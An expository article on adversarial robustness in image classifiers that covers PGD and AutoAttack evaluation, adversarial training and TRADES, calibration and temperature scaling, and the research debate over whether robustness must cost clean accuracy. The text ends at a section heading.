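# Adversarial robustness, discriminative power and calibration, and whether entropy regularisation eases the trade-off

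## Adversarial training, calibration and entropy

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately makes a small change to its input. Neural networks that label images do badly at this by default. An attacker who changes each pixel too slightly for a person to notice can usually turn a correct label into a wrong one, often one the network gives with high confidence. The standard remedy is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images instead of ordinary ones. This improves robustness only to a degree, and it has drawbacks.

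Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes that researchers use for many of these experiments. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, trained a large network of a common design without adversarial training, and it labelled 95.3 percent of test images correctly. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, used adversarial training on the same design and got 85.1 percent on clean images and 51.6 percent under attack. An ordinary network scores close to zero under such an attack, so robustness improved considerably while clean accuracy fell by about ten points. These results don't establish whether that loss is necessary.

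### Logits, probabilities and entropy

A classifier of this kind ends in a list of numbers, one per class, which researchers call logits. A function called the softmax turns the logits z into probabilities p:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose there are three classes, cat, dog and bird, with logits 2, 1 and 0. The softmax gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The prediction is "cat", and the confidence is the top probability, 0.67. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where two classes tie for the top probability.

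Training needs a score for how wrong an output is, and the usual one is cross-entropy, −ln p_y, where y is the true class. If the picture does show a cat, the cross-entropy is 0.41; if it shows a bird, 2.41. Predictive entropy needs no label at all. It measures how spread out the probabilities are:

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

The entropy in the example is 0.83. It would be 0 if one class had all the probability, and 1.10 (the logarithm of 3) if all three classes were equally likely.

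The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two sets of probabilities:

KL(p‖q) = Σ_k p_k ln(p_k / q_k)

If a perturbation swaps the logits for cat and dog, the output becomes 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09, and the KL divergence of the old output p from the new output q is 0.42. This divergence is zero only when the two outputs are identical. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) write out the relevant identity in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*: the cross-entropy of q measured against p equals the entropy of p plus KL(p‖q), here 0.83 + 0.42 = 1.25. Cross-entropy and KL divergence are equal only when the target puts all its probability on one class, as an ordinary label does, because the entropy term is then zero.

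### Searching for the worst perturbation

An attack needs a rule about what it may change. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the rule as a set S of allowed perturbations δ, most often

S = { δ : ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε }

where the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The usual ε for CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Each of the 3,072 numbers that make up an image may then move by 8 of its 255 brightness steps, up or down, so long as it remains a legal pixel value. The other common choice, the ℓ2 norm, limits the square root of the summed squared changes, and so permits a large change to a few pixels.

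Random noise of this size rarely does any harm. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review of the field by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), explains that the decision boundary lies far from a typical image in most directions. But there are nearly always some directions in which it lies very close, and an attacker tries to find one of them.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this by walking. It starts from a random point in the allowed set and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction to nudge each value so that the loss rises. It moves every value by a fixed step α in that direction, clips back whatever has strayed outside the set, and repeats:

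x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign ∇ₓL(θ, x(t), y) )

θ denotes the network's weights, L the loss and Π the clipping. For example, a pixel with value 100 may range from 92 to 108. Three upward steps of 2 from a random start at 103 give 105, 107 and 109, and the clipping reduces 109 to 108.

An attack that takes one large step needs less computation than one that takes many small steps, and it is often enough to defeat an undefended network. In an experiment by Mądry and colleagues, a one-step attack cut a network's accuracy on handwritten digits from 99.2 percent to 6.4 percent. But a one-step attack is a nearly worthless test of a defence, because training against such attacks can produce networks that withstand them but fall to nearly 0 percent accuracy under PGD. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) aims to prevent this failure.

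Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured, too optimistically, that a network able to resist PGD would resist any gradient-based attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced PGD's failures to its fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss.

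PGD with a cross-entropy loss can fail when a model is very confident. Multiplying the logits 2, 1, 0 by 100 leaves the prediction unchanged, but the top probability becomes 1 to more than forty decimal places, so the computed gradient rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. This happens with real defences. On one CIFAR-10 model with 81.3 percent clean accuracy, an improved PGD that still used cross-entropy left accuracy at 79.7 percent, while other attacks in the same study reduced it to about 40 percent. Dividing the model's logits by a constant was alone enough for ordinary PGD to measure its robustness much more accurately.

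AutoAttack is Croce and Hein's answer. It runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds:

- PGD on cross-entropy, with a step size that halves when progress stalls.
- The same search with a different loss, built on the gap between the true class's logit and a rival's, divided by a spread among the top logits. In its simplest form this loss is −0.5 for logits 2, 1, 0, and still −0.5 for 200, 100, 0.
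- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one, and for 13 it was lower by more than ten percentage points. A TRADES model fell from 56.4 to 53.1 percent, and another defence fell from 31.4 percent to zero. They present AutoAttack as a minimum test. Every measured robust accuracy is an upper limit that a better attack might lower, so the figure means little without the attack and ε used.

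### Adversarial training and TRADES

Mądry and colleagues put attack and defence into a single objective:

min over θ of E( max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) )

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the perturbation that most increases the loss, and in the outer minimization, the trainer chooses the weights that make the average worst-case loss, E(·), as small as possible. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images, replaces the images with their attacked versions, and updates the weights as usual. The extra gradient computations typically make this more than ten times slower than ordinary training, according to Zhang and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model reached 87.3 percent accuracy on clean images, 50.0 percent under 7-step PGD and 45.8 percent under 20-step PGD. A later evaluation with AutoAttack measured 44.0 percent.

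This objective never looks at the clean image. Zhang and colleagues wanted to control clean and robust performance separately, and began by splitting the error in two:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

Robust error is the share of images on which an attacker can succeed. It is the sum of clean error, where the classifier is wrong even without an attack, and boundary error, where the classifier is right but the decision boundary passes within ε of the image. The TRADES model evaluated with AutoAttack had a clean accuracy of 84.9 percent and a robust accuracy of 53.1 percent. Most of its 46.9 percent robust error was therefore boundary error, which accounted for 31.8 points, while clean error accounted for 15.1.

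Reducing one part can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which inputs are spread evenly along a line divided into segments of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that labels every segment correctly has no clean error, but its robust error is 100 percent because every point lies within ε of a segment with the other label. A classifier that always gives the same label is wrong half the time, but no perturbation can make it worse, so its robust error is only 50 percent, lower than that of the perfectly accurate classifier.

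TRADES gives each part its own term:

min over f of E( L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) )

where f(x) is the output on the clean image and x′ ranges over the perturbed versions of it. The first term rewards the right answer on clean images. The second penalises any difference between the clean and the perturbed output, and it makes no use of the label: the network pays for being inconsistent, whether or not it was right. The weight 1/λ sets the exchange rate. With a smaller network on CIFAR-10, and 20-step PGD as the attack, Zhang and colleagues found:

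| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

The last increase, from 1 to 5, reduces clean accuracy by about as much as the previous increase but improves robustness by a third as much.

Zhang and colleagues write the second term of TRADES with a general loss and use cross-entropy in these experiments, while Teymourian and colleagues describe it as a KL divergence. By the identity above, the two versions differ by the entropy of whichever output stands in for the label. Minimising the cross-entropy version therefore also pushes that entropy down, towards more confident outputs, whereas the KL version penalises only disagreement between the outputs.

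### Calibration and temperature

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort n predictions into bins B_m by confidence and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

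ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Suppose 60 of 100 predictions have an average confidence of 0.90, and 48 of them (80 percent) are right. The other 40 have an average confidence of 0.60, and 26 of them (65 percent) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8 percent.

Guo and colleagues found most of the networks they tested overconfident, with an ECE typically between 4 and 10 percent. They suggest a reason. Once a network labels nearly every training image correctly, it can still lower its cross-entropy by raising its confidence, and a large network has ample room to do so. Their cure, temperature scaling, leaves the weights alone and divides all the logits by one number T:

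p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At T = 2, the logits 2, 1, 0 become 1, 0.5, 0. The confidence in "cat" drops from 0.67 to 0.51, and the entropy rises from 0.83 to 1.02. Practitioners choose T by minimising cross-entropy on labelled data held back from training. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, tuning this single number cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5 to 1.3 percent.

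Raising the temperature doesn't change the order of the classes, so it doesn't affect accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro prove that it always increases the entropy of a classifier's output for a given input, unless all the classes are already tied. They also prove that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits guaranteed to preserve every prediction. If the only goal is less confident outputs, raising the temperature after training is enough.

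### Four properties that come apart

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the classifier labels correctly. It depends only on which class comes top.

Discriminative power is how well the network's internal features, in the layers before the output, separate the classes. It usually moves with accuracy, but not always. For example, adding a large constant to the logit for "cat" makes accuracy collapse without changing any features. A natural way to measure discriminative power is to freeze the features and train a new, simple classifier on them.

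Calibration measures whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, while uncertainty ranking measures whether its wrong answers have lower confidence than its right ones. A model that is right half the time and always reports 50 percent confidence has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. Another model might also be right half the time, but report 90 percent confidence whenever it is right and 60 percent whenever it is wrong. Its ECE is 35 percent, yet its ranking is perfect because rejecting every prediction below 75 percent confidence removes all the mistakes.

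Selective classification relies on that kind of sorting. Sournac and colleagues accept a prediction only if its predictive entropy is at or below a threshold, and pass the rest to a fallback. One common score for ranking, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The model that always reports 50 percent scores 0.5, which is no better than chance, and the other scores 1.

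Temperature scaling repairs calibration but does little for ranking. It cannot change how inputs rank by confidence when there are two classes, though with more classes it can reorder them haphazardly. For example, outputs of (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) and (0.62, 0.19, 0.19) have top probabilities of 0.52 and 0.47 at T = 2, so the first input now ranks above the second.

### What is in dispute

In the striped example, a classifier can't become robust without losing accuracy, but nobody has shown that photographs of cats and dogs lie in stripes of width ε. Some of the loss comes from the training method. Sournac and colleagues report 84.5 percent clean accuracy and 52.9 percent accuracy under AutoAttack for TRADES, compared with 88.2 and 55.4 percent for their own method on the same network. Their method's clean accuracy is still about seven points below that of ordinary training.

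*Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) proves an upper bound on ECE that shrinks as the true class keeps a wider lead under the worst perturbation, which is a reason to expect robustness to improve calibration. For ten classes and a model that misclassifies nearly half its images under attack, however, the bound is above 1 and therefore uninformative, since ECE never exceeds 1. Sournac and colleagues find that several methods raise robust accuracy but make confidence worse at ranking errors below correct predictions. Both results can hold because ECE measures the level of confidence, while ranking depends only on its order.

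Entropy regularisation discourages confident outputs during training, either by entropy maximisation, which subtracts a multiple of the predictive entropy from the loss, or by label smoothing, which moves a little of each label's probability to the other classes. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) lists both as standard calibration tools. Temperature scaling can raise entropy without changing the predicted class, so a gain in accuracy from entropy regularisation would have to come from a change in what the network learns. A gain in robust accuracy needs closer scrutiny because PGD follows the gradient of a loss that depends on confidence. A method that alters confidence may only weaken the attack (gradient masking), leaving adversarial perturbations that a better attack could find.

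## The case that robustness must cost accuracy

The striped example proves that some tasks force a choice between accuracy and robustness, but extending the argument to photographs requires a mechanism that could plausibly operate in them. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) suggest one in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. A classifier can reach very high accuracy by combining thousands of weak cues, but a small perturbation can reverse all of them at once. A robust classifier has to ignore these cues, so it loses whatever accuracy they contributed.

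### One strong feature and many weak ones

The argument uses an invented task with two equally likely labels, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

x_1 = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

x_2, …, x_(d+1) ~ N(ηy, 1), independently

Each weak feature is drawn from N(ηy, 1), the normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, so it is almost all noise, with its mean shifted slightly, by η, towards the label y. The attacker can change every feature by up to ε.

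With p = 0.95, d = 10,000, η = 0.03 and ε = 0.06, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label 51.2 percent of the time. Averaging all 10,000 weak features leaves their mean shift toward the label at 0.03 but reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.01. The mean of the average is then three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so its sign matches the label 99.87 percent of the time.

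The attacker subtracts 0.06y from every weak feature. Each change is tiny compared with the noise in that feature, but all the changes have the same sign, so they don't cancel in the average as the noise does. The mean moves from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the classifier is wrong 99.87 percent of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
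|---|---|---|
| Sign of one weak feature | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| Sign of the average of all weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% |

Tsipras and colleagues prove that ordinary training leads to the fragile classifier for a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, when the weak features are slightly stronger than here (η of at least 0.04 for d = 10,000) and p is at most 0.975. Trained on clean data, the support vector machine gets more than 99 percent accuracy on clean data and less than 1 percent under attack. Adversarial training sets the weight on every weak feature to zero and gives accuracy p both on clean data and under attack. More data would not help, since the proof assumes complete knowledge of the distribution.

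### Why no classifier escapes

One might hope that some cleverer combination of the features does well on both counts. The main theorem rules this out. If a classifier has clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ on this task, then against an attacker with ε ≥ 2η

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

For p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19, so a classifier with 99 percent clean accuracy can have at most 19 percent robust accuracy. At 96 percent clean accuracy the limit is 76 percent. At 95 percent it is also 95 percent, which a classifier can reach by using only the strong feature.

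The proof relies on the fact that, with ε = 2η, the attacker can make the weak features look exactly as if they came from the other class. Suppose an input has label +1 and its strong feature is correct. After the attack, its strong feature still points to +1, but its weak features lean towards −1. A clean input with label −1 and a wrong strong feature looks just the same. No classifier can tell the two apart, so an answer that is right for one is wrong for the other.

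The strong and weak features disagree on 5 percent of clean inputs but on 95 percent of attacked ones. Suppose a classifier sides with the strong feature in a share v of these disagreements. It loses 0.05v in clean accuracy and gains 0.95v in robust accuracy, or 19 points gained for every point lost. A classifier with 99 percent clean accuracy can have lost at most one point, so v is at most 0.2 and robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19 percent. The classifier could also gain some robust accuracy by answering against the features when they all agree, but it would lose 19 points of clean accuracy for each point gained.

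### Looking for weak features in photographs

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tried to find out whether real images contain cues of this kind. They define a feature, for a task with two classes, as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. It is useful if it correlates with the label:

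E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

A useful feature is non-robust if the correlation turns negative once the attacker has made the worst allowed change to each input:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] < 0

In the invented task, each weak feature has a correlation of about 0.03 before the attack and −0.03 after it.

In the best-known experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images that all seemed to have the wrong label. They first trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, then used 100 steps of PGD, within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, to push each training image towards another class, and relabelled it as that class. A picture of a bird, altered too slightly for a person to notice, might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on unaltered images with their true labels. If the perturbations were meaningless noise, the new network should have learned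 nothing about the real classes.

They chose the new labels either at random or by a fixed rule. With random labels, a picture's visible content has nothing to do with its label. Under the fixed rule, each class is relabelled as the next one in the list, so the visible content consistently points to a wrong answer. For example, every picture labelled "cat" visibly shows a bird. They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs sorted into nine groups of animals.

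| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10 percent on CIFAR-10. The fixed-rule result is the more convincing of the two, because a network that relied on visible content would label birds as cats and score below chance. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) found a flaw in the random-label version. PGD can also slightly strengthen robust features of the target class, and a network can learn from them when nothing else visible correlates with the labels. A linear classifier restricted to features that Goh could verify as robust reached 23.5 percent on CIFAR-10 after training on the random-label set, but only 6.8 percent after training on the fixed-rule set. The random-label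 result of 63.3 percent therefore overstates what non-robust features can do alone, but the flaw does not undermine the fixed-rule result of 43.7 percent.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove non-robust features from the data. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and altered it until it produced nearly the same activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. The result keeps the features that this network uses, while other features should no longer correlate with the label. As a control, they did the same with an ordinary network. They then trained new networks without any adversarial training, and measured robust accuracy with PGD at an ℓ2 distance of 0.25:

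| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on original images | 95.3% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt from the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial, on original images | 90.8% | 82.5% |

Changing the data alone raised robust accuracy from 4.5 to 48.2 percent, which is good evidence that ordinary networks are fragile partly because of what they can learn from the data. The table is weaker evidence that robustness lowers clean accuracy. Clean accuracy fell by ten points on the images rebuilt from the robust network, but it also fell by nearly eight in the control, so most of the drop probably comes from the rebuilding.

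### Fragility without useful features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that many adversarial perturbations don't work by reversing useful features, so removing a network's vulnerability to them need not mean giving up something useful. He searched for perturbations that fool one CIFAR-10 network while ten others, trained on the same data, still give the right answer. These fooled the targeted network 98.6 percent of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for ordinary PGD perturbations. When he repeated the fixed-rule experiment with his perturbations, the new network got 2.5 percent accuracy on the true labels, which showed that it had learned nothing useful from them.

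He also built a task in which a classifier can be robust without losing accuracy. The images are all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10 percent of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier separates black from white even if an attacker may change each pixel by 0.9, where black is −1 and white is +1. Yet a network trained until it fitted 99.9 percent of 10,000 such images, including the mislabelled ones, changed its answer on almost every test image after a perturbation of 0.01. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network.

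Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed useful features were the only source of fragility. They argue that as long as such features cause some of it, training that fixes the other causes will not make networks robust. This is a fair defence of their main claim, but it leaves open how much of the accuracy lost in adversarial training comes from giving up useful features. Nakkiran also objects to their definition. For any robust feature, one can construct a non-robust feature that has the same value on every real input and differs only on perturbed ones, so every dataset has non-robust features by this definition. The experiments are better evidence than the definition because they show what networks learn in practice.

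### Medical images

The most recent test of the idea, *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, April 2026), repeated the random-label experiment on five collections of small medical images, with perturbations of up to 4/255 per pixel. Networks trained only on the relabelled images did much better than chance on all five. Their balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, was 59.2 percent on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images in nine classes, where guessing would give 11 percent. It was 81.6 percent on PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays in two classes. Because the labels were random, Goh's objection applies here too, and some of this accuracy may come from robust features.

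Mouton and colleagues also compared ordinary networks, which can use every feature, with networks trained by TRADES. They tested both on clean images and on images with common corruptions such as blur, noise and JPEG compression. The gap on clean images ranged from about 2 to 12 points across the five collections. These are the results for PathMNIST and for OctMNIST, a collection of retinal scans:

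| Test | PathMNIST, ordinary | PathMNIST, TRADES | OctMNIST, ordinary | OctMNIST, TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 88.6% | 76.1% | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| AutoAttack, ε = 4/255 | about 0% | 57.5% | about 0% | 59.0% |
| Corrupted images | 24.9% | 45.8% | 27.7% | 60.9% |

The TRADES networks are less accurate than the ordinary networks on clean test images, which come from the same source as the training images, but more accurate on corrupted ones in four of the five collections. Weak cues seem to help mainly when the images keep the fine detail of the training set. A hospital that changes its scanner might therefore gain accuracy from robust training, although Mouton and colleagues tested only artificial corruptions and didn't train the ordinary networks to handle them. They also used only images of 32 by 32 pixels and a single network design. Because TRADES changes the whole course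 of training, the accuracy gap on clean images can't be attributed to non-robust features alone.

### Exact trade-offs in Gaussian data

Theorists have calculated the cost exactly for simple data. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, study a model that predicts a number instead of a class. The true relationship is y = ⟨x, θ₀⟩ + noise, where ⟨x, θ₀⟩ is a weighted sum of the features, and the noise has variance σ². The features are independent normal variables with variance 1. The attacker may move x by an ℓ2 distance of ε, and the best attack on a model with weights θ shifts its prediction by ε‖θ‖, away from the target. Large weights therefore make a model easier to attack. The average squared errors are

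clean error: C = σ² + ‖θ − θ₀‖²

robust error: C + ε²‖θ‖² + 2√(2/π) · ε‖θ‖ · √C

Clean error is lowest at the true weights. Javanmard and colleagues prove that the best compromises between clean and robust error all have the form θ = θ₀/(1 + γ), which shrinks the true weights θ₀ towards zero without changing their direction. With σ = 1, ‖θ₀‖ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the true weights have a clean error of 1.00 and a robust error of 2.05. Halving them raises the clean error to 1.25 and lowers the robust error to 1.76, close to its minimum.

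This trade-off remains even with infinite data, and adversarial training with enough data reaches the best compromise. But when there are fewer training examples than weights, moderate adversarial training also lowers the clean error, because shrinking the weights prevents overfitting. Tsipras and colleagues saw the same pattern in networks trained on small samples of MNIST, the standard handwritten-digit dataset.

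The result is not fully general. If σ is zero, the same formulas give no conflict at ε = 0.5, because the true weights minimise both errors. More importantly, shrinking all the weights by the same factor never changes the sign of a prediction, so a classifier that used only that sign would lose no accuracy and gain no robustness. Robust training can create a trade-off in classification only if it changes the direction of the weights.

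*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, October 2026) shows when that happens. Kumano studies a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The model receives labelled examples of a new task as part of its input, then classifies a further input without changing its weights. Kumano considers adversarial training across many such tasks. In each task, the two classes form Gaussian clouds around opposite centres, μ and −μ, with the same covariance Σ. The tasks differ in how the data are rotated.

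Without an attacker, the best classifier for such clouds weights the features by Σ⁻¹μ. With an attacker, the best weights are (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where I is the identity matrix and τ starts at zero and grows with ε. No classifier of any kind has a lower robust error. If the features are uncorrelated and feature i has variance λ_i, its weight changes from μ_i/λ_i to μ_i/(λ_i + τ). A feature with a small mean can have a large weight on clean data if its variance is very small, but adding τ removes most of that weight.

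For example, let one feature have mean 1 and variance 1, and another have mean 0.2 and variance 0.01. The best weights for clean data are 1 and 20, which give 98.7 percent accuracy. An attacker who can move the input by an ℓ2 distance of 0.25 reduces this to about 50 percent. The best robust weights, about 0.84 and 0.98, give 80 percent accuracy under attack but only 89 percent on clean data.

Kumano proves that the adversarially trained transformer has lower clean accuracy than the best possible classifier, even with unlimited tasks and examples, if the transformer has enough layers and the perturbation is smaller than the distance from the origin to μ. The accuracy gap disappears only when ε = 0, meaning there is no attack, or when r = 1, where r is the number of different variances (formally, distinct eigenvalues of Σ) among the directions that help to separate the classes. When r = 1,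 adding τ divides all the relevant weights by the same factor, so the decisions don't change. Noise of equal strength in every direction satisfies r = 1.

Photographs surely don't, since large areas of light and dark vary far more than fine detail does. But the theorem guarantees only some loss of clean accuracy, which may be negligible. In the example with two features, reducing the attacker's reach from 0.25 to 0.04 reduces the loss from ten points to about 0.03. Kumano also trained standard non-linear transformers with six layers on tasks with two classes of photographs. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 77.4 to 67.0 percent and raised robust accuracy from 27.6 to 52.8 percent. On Caltech-256, it lowered clean accuracy only from 78.0 to 74.6 percent, a difference smaller than the standard deviation between runs, and raised robust accuracy from 23.8 to 62.4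 percent.

### Testing the premises

The invented task of Tsipras and colleagues depends on having a great many independent weak features. If every pair of the 10,000 weak features had a correlation of just 0.01, the noise would no longer cancel, and the accuracy of their average would fall from 99.87 percent to about 62 percent. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are much more strongly correlated than that. The task therefore describes pixels poorly if taken literally, though a network could still combine pixels into features that are closer to independent.

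Tsipras and colleagues checked the premise on MNIST with a linear classifier that separates fives from sevens. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels that barely correlate with the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored every pixel below a certain correlation, as the theory predicts. They point out that some of the weakest correlations may be accidents of a finite training set, in which case ignoring them would not reduce accuracy on new images. The fixed-rule experiment is better evidence for photographs, because it shows that CIFAR-10 contains fragile cues that generalise to new images, whether or not they resemble 10,000 independent features.

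The size of the perturbation matters as well. The theorem requires ε to be at least twice the signal in a weak feature. At ε = 0.01, a third of that signal, averaging the weak features would still give 97.7 percent under attack, better than the strong feature on both counts. In real images nobody can read off η, but one can vary ε and watch the clean accuracy. On MNIST, an adversarially trained network got 99.36 percent at ε = 0.1, no worse than the 99.31 percent of ordinary training, and 97.37 percent at ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, Tsipras and colleagues found a loss at every ℓ∞ perturbation size they tried:

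| ε in training and attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 92.2% | – |
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% |
| 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% |

The networks never train on clean images, which might alone explain their loss of clean accuracy. When half of each batch was clean, clean accuracy at 8/255 rose to 84.7 percent, but robust accuracy fell to 37.6 percent.

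Networks that weren't trained to be robust show a similar pattern. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and fitted a curve relating their accuracy to the size of the perturbation needed to fool them. On that curve, the ℓ∞ perturbation needed to fool a network with 80 percent accuracy is only about a third as large as for a network with 60 percent. This is consistent with the idea that extra accuracy comes from fragile cues, but the networks also differed in design, and a correlation among 18 of them can't establish the cause.

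The most important premise is that the strong feature is imperfect. In the invented task, robustness never has to lower accuracy by more than 1 − p, the error rate of the strong feature. If p = 0.999, a classifier could be 99.9 percent accurate with or without an attack. For the theorem to explain the whole ten-point loss on CIFAR-10, the robust features of those photographs would have to be wrong about 15 percent of the time, however well a network used them.

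People recognise photographs without being fooled by such small perturbations, which is a reason to doubt that robustness must reduce accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues answer that networks outperform people on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use fragile cues that people ignore. Giving up those cues might explain a loss of accuracy as large as the networks' lead over people, but not a larger one.

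The measured results also differ from the invented task in one respect. In that task, the robust classifier is equally accurate with and without an attack, whereas an attack makes the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from the previous section misclassify a further third of the test images. That network has lost ten points of accuracy and still relies on fragile features, so it is not at the limit that the theorem describes.

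An existence proof refutes the general claim that enough data and a good enough model will always give both accuracy and robustness, but it doesn't establish what happens in natural images. Ilyas and colleagues themselves describe a closely related task in which a classifier with perfect accuracy and robustness exists. Adversarial training finds it, but ordinary training learns a fragile classifier instead. Showing that natural images force a trade-off would require an upper limit on how accurately any classifier could label them from robust features alone. Experiments with trained networks provide only lower limits, because a better network might always do more with the same features. The finding that images of different classes lie much further apart than the usual ε suggests that the upper limit could be close to 100 percent.

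## The case that the loss can be avoided

If robust features are enough to label photographs almost perfectly, the accuracy lost in adversarial training must have a cause other than the photographs. Researchers have blamed too few training examples, networks that are too simple, a badly chosen training target, and training methods that generalise poorly. More than one of these may contribute, but they require different remedies. These explanations all depend on there being a classifier that is both accurate and robust.

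### Classes that lie far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, looked for evidence of such a classifier in the distances between images. For every training image they found the nearest training image with a different label, measuring distance by the largest difference in any pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm). They then did the same for every test image. These are the smallest distances they found, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1:

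| Dataset | Two training images | Test and training image | Usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |

The measurements for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few duplicated or very noisy images. On CIFAR-10, the closest pair of images with different labels differs by 54 brightness steps in at least one pixel value, while the attacker can change each value by only 8. The attacker cannot reach the same input from two images of different classes, whereas in the striped example every input can be reached this way.

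Yang and colleagues prove that a robust and accurate classifier exists whenever classes are separated in this way. Let X_i be the set of all images of class i, and suppose any two classes are at least 2r apart. The classifier computes

f_i(x) = dist(x, X_i) / r

for each class and chooses the class with the smallest value. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106. A picture of a cat is at distance 0 from the cats and at least 0.212 from the dogs. After a perturbation of 0.031, it is at most 0.031 from the cats and still at least 0.181 from the dogs, so the answer doesn't change. The function is also smooth, in the sense that moving the input by some distance changes each f_i by at most that distance divided by r. (Mathematicians call such a function locally Lipschitz.)

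The weak point is that X_i has to contain every possible picture of a cat, while the training set has only 5,000. A new picture of a cat is not at distance 0 from any of these, and may well be closer to a training picture of a dog. The measured separation doesn't rule this out, because almost any two unrelated photographs, including two of different cats, differ by 54 brightness steps somewhere. So the measurements are good evidence that the usual perturbations don't turn one class into another, but they don't show how to recognise a class.

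Yang and colleagues also tested whether an ordinary neural network could represent such a classifier. They trained one on CIFAR-10 with access to the test images, and it reached 100.00 percent clean accuracy and 99.99 percent accuracy under attack on those images. They acknowledge that this is cheating, but it shows that a network of standard design can be both accurate and robust on nearly all of these images.

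### Robustness that doesn't carry over

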